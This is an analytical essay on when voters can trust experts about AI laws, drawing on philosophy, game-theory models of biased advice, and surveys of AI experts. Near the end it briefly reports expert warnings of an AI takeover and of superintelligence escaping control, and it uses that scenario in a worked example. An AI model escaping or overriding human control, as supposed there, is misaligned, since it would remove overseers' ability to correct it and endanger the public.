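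A bias is harder for a layperson to detect when a whole field shares it. Researchers competing for money may all exaggerate their evidence to outsiders, and their agreement then hides the exaggeration. Comparing interests also helps little when both sides have a stake, as Anthropic and the AI Futures Project do in their disagreement over the six-week delay.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can check it without the expert's knowledge because a statement can be esoteric (checkable only by experts) at one time and exoteric (checkable by anyone) later. Hardly anyone alive today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special knowledge. Luck is an even less likely explanation when a question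 has countless possible answers, such as how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Once a few experts have proved themselves, a layperson has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

Laypeople can judge an expert by track record only when results come soon and anyone can recognise them. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build up a track record of preventing them. People who forecast next year's AI capabilities do get results to learn from, but skill at predicting what models will do doesn't guarantee skill at predicting what a law will do.

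### Anderson's climate test

Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. She argues that a democracy can base policy on science its voters don't understand, as long as they can judge whom to trust. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge this by asking four questions.

| What to assess | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A ladder that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field |
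| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past fraud, selective use of data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding review by other scientists, repeating refuted claims, promoting theories that the public knows to be baseless |
| Consensus | Reviews of published research, surveys of experts, reports by scientific academies |

To show how easy this is, Anderson searched the web for "global warming" and used only the first few results and their prominent links. Wikipedia led her to a review of published papers, of which 75% accepted that humans were warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In a survey, 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause. Sceptics had a petition with a claimed 31,072 signatures, but when *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science,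 it found only one active researcher.

Yet in a 2010 poll, only half of Americans thought that most scientists believed global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson concludes that citizens can make these judgements but often aren't inclined to. She blames misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and people's tendency to trust experts whose conclusions suit their values.

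She cites an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When the same authors called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them. Showing people good credentials clearly isn't enough to make them accept someone as an expert.

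Climate change is also a favourable example, since researchers had measured the consensus in several ways. Where there is no consensus yet, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. That may be good advice about what to believe, but it doesn't tell a citizen how to vote on an AI bill, and rejecting the bill or not voting also has consequences.

### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these criteria are good signs of reliability but denies that laypeople can use them to tell whether they are trusting the right side, because people on both sides already use them. Climate sceptics can point to eminent scientists, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They dismiss the consensus as groupthink and say that mainstream scientists are chasing grants. Levy argues that a layperson would need expertise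 to answer them, because the answer depends on how far researchers in that field can properly rely on one another and whether research grants distort findings as oil money does. A layperson can't treat every sign of such reliance as a fault, since even a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust.

Track records can be just as hard to judge. Levy's example is the dispute over Covid lockdowns. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the virus, but they also slowed the economy, and researchers still can't agree how many people the 2008 recession killed. One study put the extra cancer deaths in developed countries at more than 250,000, while another found that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If experts can't settle such questions years later, a layperson can't say whose predictions were right. The side effects of an AI rule could be at least as hard to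 add up.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgement on a question in someone else's field. Levy thinks laypeople do much the same thing when they choose between experts who disagree, but with even less knowledge. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts. On Levy's account, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a broadcaster will trust the guests it presents as experts. If that existing trust is misplaced, checking credentials more carefully won't help.

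Levy's argument is convincing for a long-running dispute with skilled and well-credentialed advocates on both sides. It is much weaker elsewhere, as Levy partly concedes. He accepts that the criteria filter out some unreliable sources, and that disputes don't usually last when a plain record could settle them. Experts don't dispute much of what a citizen needs to know about an AI bill, such as which companies it covers and what they must report.

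Levy also sets the bar higher than Goldman, who asks only whether a layperson can reasonably give one expert more credence than another, without necessarily picking a winner. Someone who learns that one of two rivals is being paid to take a position might move from 50% to 60% in favour of the other. Levy could answer that the other expert may have interests that are harder to see, so the shift might be a mistake. That is a good reason to make the shift small, but hardly a reason to make none. His objection is stronger when one side fakes the signs that laypeople rely on. He notes that industry-backed sceptics have set up their own institutions and prizes, which may lead a layperson to shift credence in the wrong direction.

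Levy advises individuals to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful advice. He puts more hope in changing the conditions under which people decide. As towns grew and traders no longer knew one another, trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation gave buyers other reasons for confidence. Levy wants similar institutions to make reliable experts easier to recognise. For AI policy, a public register of experts' predictions about new laws would be a modest start, as long as someone independent judged which predictions had come true.

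### Replacing your judgement or taking advice

A citizen who has found a trustworthy expert could replace their own view with the expert's or weigh the two together. The philosophers Linda Zagzebski, Arnon Keren and Thomas Grundmann defend versions of the first option. On this view, an authority's word replaces a layperson's own reasons for and against a claim, rather than being added to them. Zagzebski's argument starts from self-trust. In a passage that Dellsén quotes, she argues that if you trust your own careful judgement, consistency commits you to trusting others who are as careful and as well placed as you are. It seems to follow that you should trust better-placed people even more.

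Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, prefers to treat the expert as an adviser whose testimony a layperson weighs along with everything else they know. Her main worry is that if an expert's word replaced all of a layperson's own reasons, the layperson would have no grounds for rejecting an absurd or monstrous claim. A defender of replacement can answer that such a claim is a sign that the speaker isn't an authority, but laypeople need some judgement of their own to recognise that sign.

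In ordinary cases, replacing your opinion with an expert's leads to nearly the same conclusion as treating the expert as an adviser whose opinion you weigh with your own. Suppose an expert answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, you answer correctly 60% of the time, and your errors are independent. When you disagree, the expert is right in six cases out of seven, so it would be a mistake to overrule them. If you replace your opinion with the expert's, you will be 90% confident in their answer whatever you thought beforehand. If you treat the expert as an adviser, you will be 93% confident in their answer when you already agreed with it and 86% when you didn't. Your opinion adds less than these figures imply if it came from a news story that the expert has also read.

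The two views differ most when the layperson has strong evidence of their own. If you are right 99% of the time on some question and the same expert contradicts you, there is still a 92% chance that you are right. Citizens sometimes have such evidence. Anderson points out that laypeople often know things about their own circumstances that bear on a scientific question, and a nurse may know better than any AI researcher whether hospital staff would have time to fill in an incident report. An AI bill also raises questions in engineering, law and economics, and an expert in one of these fields is a layperson in the others. The adviser model is therefore better for most policy questions, though replacement is better for narrow technical ones, such as whether a test can detect a particular ability.

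### Why knowing the means gives no authority over the ends

Douglas (2009) observes that people may all want to reduce the harm from air pollution, yet their policy will fail unless somebody can tell them which pollutants are dangerous. But scientists who know which pollutants are dangerous have no special authority on how much a society should pay to remove them. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour along these lines, in which citizens choose a society's aims, while experts and officials do much of the work of finding the means.

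David Estlund, another political philosopher, argues that even if some people knew best what a society ought to do, that wouldn't entitle them to decide for everyone else. He calls the inference from knowing best to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to take your cigarettes away.

In a review of Coady's book, Alexandra suggests another difference between facts and values. "The expert told me to" is normally a good defence for someone who acted on technical advice, but a poor one for someone who did wrong on a morally wiser friend's advice, because we still hold them responsible for their own choice. Coady goes further and denies that there can be moral experts at all, arguing that morality is too vast and shapeless a subject. Alexandra replies that the same could be said of history,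 which plainly has experts.

*What Do Experts Know* warns that experts often mix values from outside their field into their advice. Sometimes they can hardly avoid it. A tester, for example, may have to declare an AI model safe or unsafe without being certain. If releasing a dangerous model would be 9 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the tester should block any model that has more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it would be 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two testers who agree that the chance is 5% can therefore give opposite verdicts, and a citizen who accepts either verdict is also accepting a view about how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, and Douglas is one of the main people who revived it.

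Asking the tester for the 5% and letting the public set the limit reduces the influence of the tester's values but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to decide whether a borderline test result counts as a warning. Anderson accepts that value judgements can be legitimate in applied science. She says scientists have no special expertise in making them, so ordinary people are entitled to object when scientists leave out important values or build in bad ones.

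### Six conditions for justified deference

A citizen can justifiably defer to experts on a policy question to the extent that six conditions hold. These conditions apply to any technical subject, and AI experts meet some of them much better than others.

1. The field has real expertise. Its members answer new questions more accurately than outsiders do. Knowing the literature isn't enough, since, as Goldman notes, people can know all the evidence in a field and still be largely wrong about its main questions.
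2. The experts agree enough. They needn't agree about everything: specialists who are divided over how dangerous AI is might still agree that a particular rule would be easy to evade.
3. Their views are independent. They used different evidence or methods, or at least had a real chance of catching one another's mistakes.
4. Their interests do not distort their advice. Hardly any expert is free of interests, so a useful check is whether people with opposite interests reach the same conclusion.
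5. Laypeople can identify them. The signs that the public can see must go with accuracy and be hard to fake.
6. The question is factual. "Would this rule reduce serious incidents?" qualifies, but "Is that worth a year's delay to new medicines?" doesn't.

If the field has no real expertise, or the question isn't factual, there is nothing to defer to. If agreement, independence or impartiality is only weak, a citizen can still move part of the way towards the experts' view. Unlike the other conditions, the fifth can fail even when the experts are excellent. Voters who followed them would then choose good policies, but by luck, and their trust would be blind in the way Hardwig described.

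## Models of advice from experts with interests of their own

Often the only experts voters can ask have a stake in the answer. Goldman recommends trusting such experts less. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out how much less, using models in which an adviser says whatever serves their own ends and the listener knows it. In most of these models, the correct choice is the one the listener would make if they knew everything the adviser knows.

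### Advice that nobody can check

Economists call advice "cheap talk" if giving it requires no sacrifice and the listener can't check it. If adviser and listener want exactly the same thing, the adviser can tell the whole truth and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the advice is worthless, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that between these extremes the adviser can credibly give only a rough answer, which gets rougher as the two sides' aims move apart.

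*Expert Captured Democracies* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and Roy, 2020) gives a numerical example, applied here to a testing rule. A law will set the number of days of testing required before each AI release. The best number for voters is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 96, and only an expert knows it. The expert is more cautious than the voters and always wants six days more than that number. If voters believed any exact number they heard, the expert would add six to the true one. Voters would expect this and subtract six, so the expert would add more, and voters would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

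A choice of three rough answers avoids this problem:

| Expert's answer | Days that would suit voters | Days voters then choose |
|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0 to 8 | 4 |
| "Medium" | 8 to 40 | 24 |
| "Long" | 40 to 96 | 68 |

An expert who knows that 20 days would suit voters wants 26. Answering "medium" leads to 24 days and "long" leads to 68, so the expert does better by answering honestly. The categories have to be unequal so that an expert at the border between two of them gains nothing by choosing the higher one. For example, an expert who knows that the right number is 8 wants 14, which is halfway between the 4 days that "short" leads to and the 24 that "medium" leads to. The advice is therefore least precise in the direction the expert leans, with "long" covering a range of 56 days and "short" only eight. If the expert wanted at least 24 more days than voters do, voters could no longer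 believe even rough answers.

The model assumes that voters know which way the expert leans and by how much. A voter who mistakes a cautious expert for a neutral one will misread all three answers.

### What a surprising endorsement tells you

Bias can also make advice more useful, as the political scientist Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). For example, an industry expert might oppose every unhelpful rule and 80% of helpful ones. If half of 100 proposed rules are helpful, the expert will oppose all 50 unhelpful ones and 40 of the helpful ones. When a voter hears that the expert opposes a rule, the chance that it is helpful falls only from 50% to about 44% (40 in 90). The expert endorses the other ten rules, which are all helpful, so an endorsement raises the chance to 100%.

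*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A leader can learn more from a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser, because the surprise is a warning that something is wrong with a proposal.

The 100% figure assumes that the industry expert never endorses an unhelpful rule. But a company might endorse one that would burden its smaller rivals more than itself. If the expert endorses even 5% of unhelpful rules, an endorsement raises the chance that the rule is helpful to only 80%, and at 20%, voters learn nothing from an endorsement. Surprising advice is therefore informative only to listeners who understand what the adviser wants.

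Calvert also found that it can be rational to seek out advisers who share your leanings. For example, a voter may already be 80% sure that a rule would help. A neutral adviser who is right 70% of the time can't change this voter's mind, since a "no" lowers the voter's confidence only to 63%. A safety campaigner who supports every helpful rule and 80% of unhelpful ones will oppose the rule only 4% of the time, but when they do, the voter can be sure it wouldn't help. The campaigner is therefore more useful to this voter than the neutral adviser, but would be useless if they supported every rule.

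### When to believe a stranger

Voters often know little about an adviser's aims. In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins (1998) asked when such voters can still learn from advice. In their model, a speaker who may be lying tells an uncertain voter that one of two options is better or worse than the other. Without outside help, the speaker persuades the voter only if the voter thinks the speaker knows which option is better and wants the same outcome as the voter.

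Outside forces can make up for a lack of trust. Lupia (2004) lists three: a chance that somebody will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and effort that the voter can see took a lot of time or money. Jurors believe witnesses they have never met partly because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and perjury is a crime. A company that would gain $10 million from a false safety claim has no financial reason to make it if there is a one in five chance of a $100 million fine. Effort is a weaker guide, because a company's heavy spending against a rule shows that the rule matters to the company, but not whether the rule would reduce harm.

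Voters can be persuaded under these conditions and still be wrong, because a speaker who only seems to be knowledgeable or to share their aims will be just as convincing as one who really is knowledgeable and shares them. According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, voters can sometimes avoid this problem by listening to what people tell their own side. For instance, what a company tells its shareholders about the cost of a testing rule may be more reliable than what it tells the public, especially as the law punishes companies for misleading investors.

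### When rivals reveal the truth between them

A voter could also listen to both sides, but this is of limited help when their statements are cheap talk. Suppose the industry expert and the safety campaigner both comment on a rule that has a 50% chance of being helpful. In 80% of cases, the expert opposes the rule and the campaigner supports it, so the voter still sees a 50% chance that it is helpful. In the other 20%, either the expert supports the rule or the campaigner opposes it, and the voter learns whether it is helpful.

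Rival experts are much more useful if they have to produce evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, with models of disclosure, in which they can hide evidence but can't fake it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied disclosure in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* and found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove the listener's need to know the subject or see through tactics. As Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition, at least one party must want people to know the truth, whatever it is. For example, opponents of a testing rule will publish the proof if the rule would do harm, and its supporters will do so if it would help.

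The argument fails if both sides would rather hide the same fact. A company trying to impress investors and a campaign group trying to alarm the public might both prefer not to mention that a new model is less capable than it seems. It also fails if only one side has the evidence, since a campaign group can't publish test results it has never seen. Rules that force companies to disclose results could therefore make public debate more informative, even if they did nothing else. But laypeople must also be able to recognise proof, which they often can't do in a technical dispute.

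### How a biased expert can capture policy

In the models so far, the listener makes the decision. In most democracies voters choose between parties, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this changes the effect of biased advice. Their model has two parties that care only about winning and know no more than the voters. Each commits to a policy before the election.

The expert who wants six more days of testing than voters do can shift policy by six days without revealing any information. Without an expert, both parties would promise 48 days, the voters' best guess, because a party that promised anything else would lose. With an expert, voters see an endorsement after both parties have announced their policies. If one party stays at 48 days and the other moves to 54, the expert will endorse the second whenever the number of days that would suit voters best is above 45. Voters can work this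 out, so they follow the endorsement, and the second party wins 53% of the time. The first party therefore has to match it. Both end up promising 54 days, and voters learn nothing from the endorsement because the two policies are the same.

Moderately biased experts do the most damage this way. Voters stop following the endorsements of an expert whose aims differ greatly from theirs, so the parties have less reason to please that expert.

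If the expert instead gives advice about policies before the parties choose, and endorses neither party afterwards, both parties promise what voters want after hearing the advice. That is 4, 24 or 68 days, depending on the advice. Voters can't lose from this, and they gain whenever the advice is informative. The result is the same as in a direct democracy, where voters hear the expert and then set the policy themselves.

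Voters do better still if this expert gives advice first and endorses a party later. The parties now move their policies towards what the expert wants in order to win the endorsement, so the expert has less reason to exaggerate and can give more precise advice. The expert now has five possible answers instead of three rough ones, and none covers a range of more than 24 days. Voters usually get six days more testing than they would like, but the policy follows the facts much more closely.

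The model's formulas give the following typical errors for the 96-day example. (Each figure is the square root of the average squared error, which counts large errors heavily, as the model does.)

| Arrangement | Typical distance from what suits voters |
|---|---|
| Endorsements only | 28.4 days |
| No expert | 27.7 days |
| Advice only, or direct democracy | 13.5 days |
| Advice, then endorsements | 8.6 days |
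| The expert controls both parties | 6.0 days |
| The expert controls one party and a populist party opposes it | 5.7 days |

In the last arrangement, the expert's party always promises six days more than would suit voters, and an uninformed populist party that wants to please voters always promises 90 days. Voters elect whichever party promises fewer days, so the expert's party loses only when it promises more than 90, which happens one time in eight. Voters therefore get nearly all the benefit of the expert's knowledge, and the expert's party can never get more than 90 days.

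This ranking depends on several assumptions. If the expert wanted more than about 27 extra days, advice and endorsements together would leave voters worse off than having no expert. The parties must also commit to particular policies. If they only pick candidates with known views, both choose someone who thinks like the typical voter, and the advantage over direct democracy disappears. Finally, the expert must be unable to make a binding promise about what to disclose. An expert who could would promise to tell voters everything, and voters would then do better to decide for themselves.

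The model has only one expert, which Chakraborty and colleagues regard as the worst case for voters. If three or more experts know the same facts and speak at the same time, they can all tell the truth, because the public will ignore a lone dissenter, so nobody gains by lying alone. But experts who share a bias could still gain by lying together. The more practical lesson is that experts help voters more by explaining which rules would work before parties choose their policies than by only backing a party afterwards.

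### Choosing experts by their past success

Voters might avoid all these problems by judging experts on their track records, which doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to test whether these records identify the best experts when everyone can see the records and nobody has a reason to lie.

The simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing from six possibilities between never and always. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far, and each then moves partway towards the average belief of those with the best records. Some consult only the top 5% and others as much as the top half. Huang ran the simulation 600 times, with 100 steps each, and compared it with a version in which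 scientists rated one another but relied only on their own tosses.

Following the best records made the community less accurate. It also greatly weakened the link between how many people trusted a scientist and how accurate that scientist's beliefs were. An outsider who trusted the community's most respected members would therefore have had a poor guide.

Early luck can make a worse forecaster look better than a good one. Suppose one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%. The worse forecaster has a 25% chance of being ahead after five predictions each, and still about a 12% chance after 50. In Huang's simulation, scientists who are lucky at the start attract followers immediately, and their mistakes spread. The scientists' beliefs then become so similar that later predictions hardly distinguish good scientists from bad ones.

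Huang tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time. When scientists waited to see 50 tosses before listening to anyone, accuracy rose sharply. When half chose whom to consult at random, accuracy improved only a little, because some now listened to poor forecasters. A model by Bruner and Holman gives a more hopeful result. Its scientists learn slowly whom to consult and see only the results of those they have consulted, so an early lucky streak has less influence.

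Huang found that track records worked well once they were long enough. But the results of AI laws come slowly, so people who want to rank experts by their past success with such laws may have to do so while the records still depend heavily on luck.

### Why experts should answer to amateurs

Bendor and Swistak (2024), in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, argue that even if voters are bad at assessing experts, leaving the job to other experts can't be the whole answer. If a regulator's director reviews the staff but nobody reviews the director, appointing a supervisor for the director leaves the supervisor unreviewed. Because the number of people is finite, the chain of reviewers must either end with someone who answers to nobody or loop back on itself. A small loop at the top isn't enough, because its members could review one another and still be unaccountable to everyone else, as Caesar,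 Pompey and Crassus could have been in Rome.

Bendor and Swistak prove that an organisation avoids rule by one person or a closed group only if every member is reviewed by every other, either directly or through a chain of other members. They regard this mutual review as the essence of democracy. Elections create such chains, because officials answer to politicians, who answer to voters, who are subject to the officials' decisions.

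Somebody in these chains will have to review a specialist whose knowledge they don't share. An AI regulator needs engineers, biologists and lawyers, and almost nobody has mastered all three fields. Specialists could avoid review by outsiders only if the leading members of each profession answered to nobody outside it. Those leaders would form a closed group at the top, and the engineers and lawyers in it couldn't hold each other to account. Dictatorships have the same difficulty, since no dictator can master every field. Bendor and Swistak therefore think scholars have worried too much about ignorant voters and too little about ignorant leaders.

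Bendor and Swistak's proof shows that amateurs must review experts, but not that they will do it well. They accept that some reviews are much harder than others. The director of a veterans' hospital is easier to judge than the head of the State Department, because there is better information on the hospital's performance. Interviewed in *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison, 2024), Bendor gives baseball and drug development as fields with clear records of success and failure. A regulator whose main task is to prevent rare AI catastrophes would be among the hardest to review.

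Citizens can defer to experts and still review them, because deciding what to believe is separate from deciding who should hold power. For example, a voter can accept a regulator's view on whether a test detects dangerous abilities and still vote out the government that appointed the regulator.

### When majorities hand over power and take it back

Governments sometimes let unelected experts make decisions as well as give advice. Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, writing in ProMarket, explain why a majority would agree to this. In their example, policy A gives 60 of 100 voters a benefit of 11 each and the other 40 nothing, while policy B gives everyone 10. The majority would vote for A, which yields 660 in total. Experts who want the greatest total benefit would choose B, which yields 1,000.

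The 60 lose a little from B today, but delegating to the experts insures them against later losses, since they may not stay in the majority. If they expect to get 11 whenever they are in the majority and nothing otherwise, they should prefer the experts unless their chance of staying in the majority is above 10/11 (about 91%).

Gratton and Edenhofer identify three long-run outcomes. If majorities change often and the experts' decisions favour different groups at different times, every majority keeps the experts in place. If majorities last, or the main issue keeps changing, hardly anyone delegates. Delegation is unstable when majorities are moderately secure and the experts' decisions keep favouring the same side. That side delegates whenever it is in power, and its opponents take the power back from the experts when they replace it.

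UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* gives the example of Germany's limit on government borrowing, which both main parties supported in 2009. After the constitutional court interpreted the limit strictly in 2023, it seemed likely to keep favouring people who wanted low spending, and the centre-left pressed for reform. An independent AI regulator might lose support in the same way if its decisions always burdened the same companies or regions, even if they were good for the country as a whole.

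Gratton and Edenhofer also argue that stronger checks on government can backfire. The checks make each election safer, but voters who trust them may see less danger in electing a leader with authoritarian aims, so the long-run risk grows.

In their model, experts want what is best for everyone, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues assume that experts have aims of their own. Such aims would make delegation less attractive. If they reduced the benefit of the experts' policy from 10 to 8 for each voter, the majority should delegate only if its chance of staying in power was below 73%.

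## Whether AI policy has experts worth deferring to

Several kinds of specialist give advice on AI bills. Machine-learning researchers study how AI systems learn and what they can do. Safety researchers, many of them at AI companies or nonprofits, study how the systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Policy scholars, mostly lawyers and political scientists, study how governments write and enforce rules, and economists study how companies and workers respond to those rules. Company staff know which tests their employer already runs. Few people know all of these subjects well, so on most AI bills nearly every expert lacks expertise in some of the subjects that matter.

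Judging a bill that requires AI models to be tested before release takes several kinds of expertise. A safety researcher or a biologist can judge whether the tests would reveal that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Economists and former regulators can judge whether companies would comply or move their training abroad. A lawyer would know whether the agency could block a release without losing in court. Suppose the bill works only if the testing, the companies' response and the legal authority all work out, and a specialist in each predicts that it will. If each specialist is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 51%.

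Other people know government but not AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), more than half of the 1,028 officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

### What AI experts think

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults the same questions. The experts answered between August and October, and the public answered in August. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares their answers. Some of the figures below come from a separate chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

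| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will probably benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |
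| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The two groups disagree widely about what AI will do but have similar views on regulation. A citizen who adopted the majority view among these experts would become much more optimistic about AI but would still worry that the government will regulate it too little.

Some of the gap probably comes from knowledge. About half of the experts (51%) thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers, compared with 19% of the public, and experts were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. They had presumably seen evidence about self-driving vehicles that most people hadn't. But whether AI will be good for the country also depends on what a person values and who gains. Three-quarters of the experts and a quarter of the public expected to benefit personally, and both groups may be right about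 themselves. Knowledge also seems unlikely to explain much of the difference between male and female experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to be good for the country, compared with only 36% of the women.

Pew's researchers counted people as experts if they had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences, lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI. Since the conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, the sample includes both people who build models and people who study their effects. The answers represent only the experts who replied. They are also old for a fast-moving field, though *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still relied on them.

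Experts can also misjudge how other people live. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more. Only 27% of adults said they do. The experts may be closer to the truth, because people often use AI without noticing. But an expert who assumes people notice would overrate any rule that relies on users to report problems.

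In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). Nearly all the students had worked in computing or another technical field. They supported the use of AI more than the public did, but were no more supportive of regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also cite research on other technologies in which specialists were especially tolerant of risks from their own field. If AI researchers are like this, a panel made up only of them would understate the danger. But familiarity may also correct exaggerated fears, and an opinion survey can't show whether specialists underestimate the risks or other people overestimate them.

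*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews other surveys that found broad support for regulation among AI experts. In one that compared experts with American voters, both groups favoured regulation, but voters thought that risks to society as a whole were more likely and would do more damage, and they wanted slower development. So experts aren't generally more worried about AI than the public, although some are certainly warning of its dangers.

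### From worry to a particular law

An expert who worries about weak regulation may still oppose most of the proposed bills. Prominent AI researchers publicly disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 specialists on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 98% agreed that these companies should let outsiders audit their models. But someone can think a company should do something without expecting it to make much difference. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts a more useful question, whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk if the developers of large AI models adopted it. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to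 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing information about security threats would be.

These are solid majorities, but a citizen could easily apply them to the wrong law. In the survey, "audits" meant safety assessments of a model before release, which are closer to pre-release testing than to the annual audits that Illinois will require. The experts also judged what would happen if developers adopted a measure, but a law has that effect only if it gets developers to adopt a measure they haven't already adopted. And with only 76 experts, a result of 70% could easily be off by ten points, even if they had been selected at random from the whole field.

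Experts disagree much more about how soon AI could become uncontrollable. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. That month the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to overtake every human expert before 2029, and a middle estimate of 2040 for full automation.

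The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it is hard to find a middle ground between this view and *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The same difficulty arises with laws. Strict limits on who may build powerful models could be vital if AI is about to escape human control, but otherwise they may mostly protect the largest companies from competition. A compromise could be too weak in the first case and still harmful in the second.

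However, experts can disagree about the danger and still agree about the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict limit would prevent ten units of harm if AI is about to become uncontrollable and cause two units if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that AI is about to become uncontrollable, the limit helps on average when 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in six. Two experts who put *p* at 20% and 80% should both support the limit, but a third who puts it at 10% should oppose it, despite nearly agreeing with the first about the danger. A voter therefore learns more by asking experts what would change their minds about a bill than by asking how worried they are.

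### How often safety researchers agree

Panels and surveys rarely show how often specialists reach the same judgement separately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this for AI safety research. They needed human judgements to test whether AI models could tell good research proposals from bad ones. The best model's choices matched the experts' 60% of the time. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

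Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues compared researchers who had been in different discussions, so neither could have persuaded the other. These researchers agreed in 68% of the 65 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident, but in only 49% of all 353 comparisons.

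The study's main figure is higher: other researchers would match the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time on 92 selected pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, so the 77% describes unusually clear cases. A more standard measure gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

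If one proposal in each pair really is better, these rates give a rough idea of how accurate the researchers are. Two judges who are each right with probability *p*, and whose errors are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
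| The 92 clearest pairs | 77% | 87% |

Judges can therefore have some skill even when their rate of agreement is low. But judges who share mistakes agree more often than the formula allows for, so their true accuracy could be lower. The 53% is also so close to chance that the researchers' first impressions may have been no better than guessing.

The judges in *TASTE* assessed research proposals, not policies, and had only 90 minutes for 15 of them. A reader on LessWrong doubted that they had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Some disagreements arose only because a researcher had misread a proposal, and more time would presumably have resolved those. Others were about how well a technique would work, which is much more like a disagreement about policy. Someone comparing two laws would also have to predict how companies would react. But a law and its alternatives may differ more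 than two research proposals do, which would make the better one easier to identify.

### How well experts have predicted AI

Forecasts are a better test of expertise because they can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

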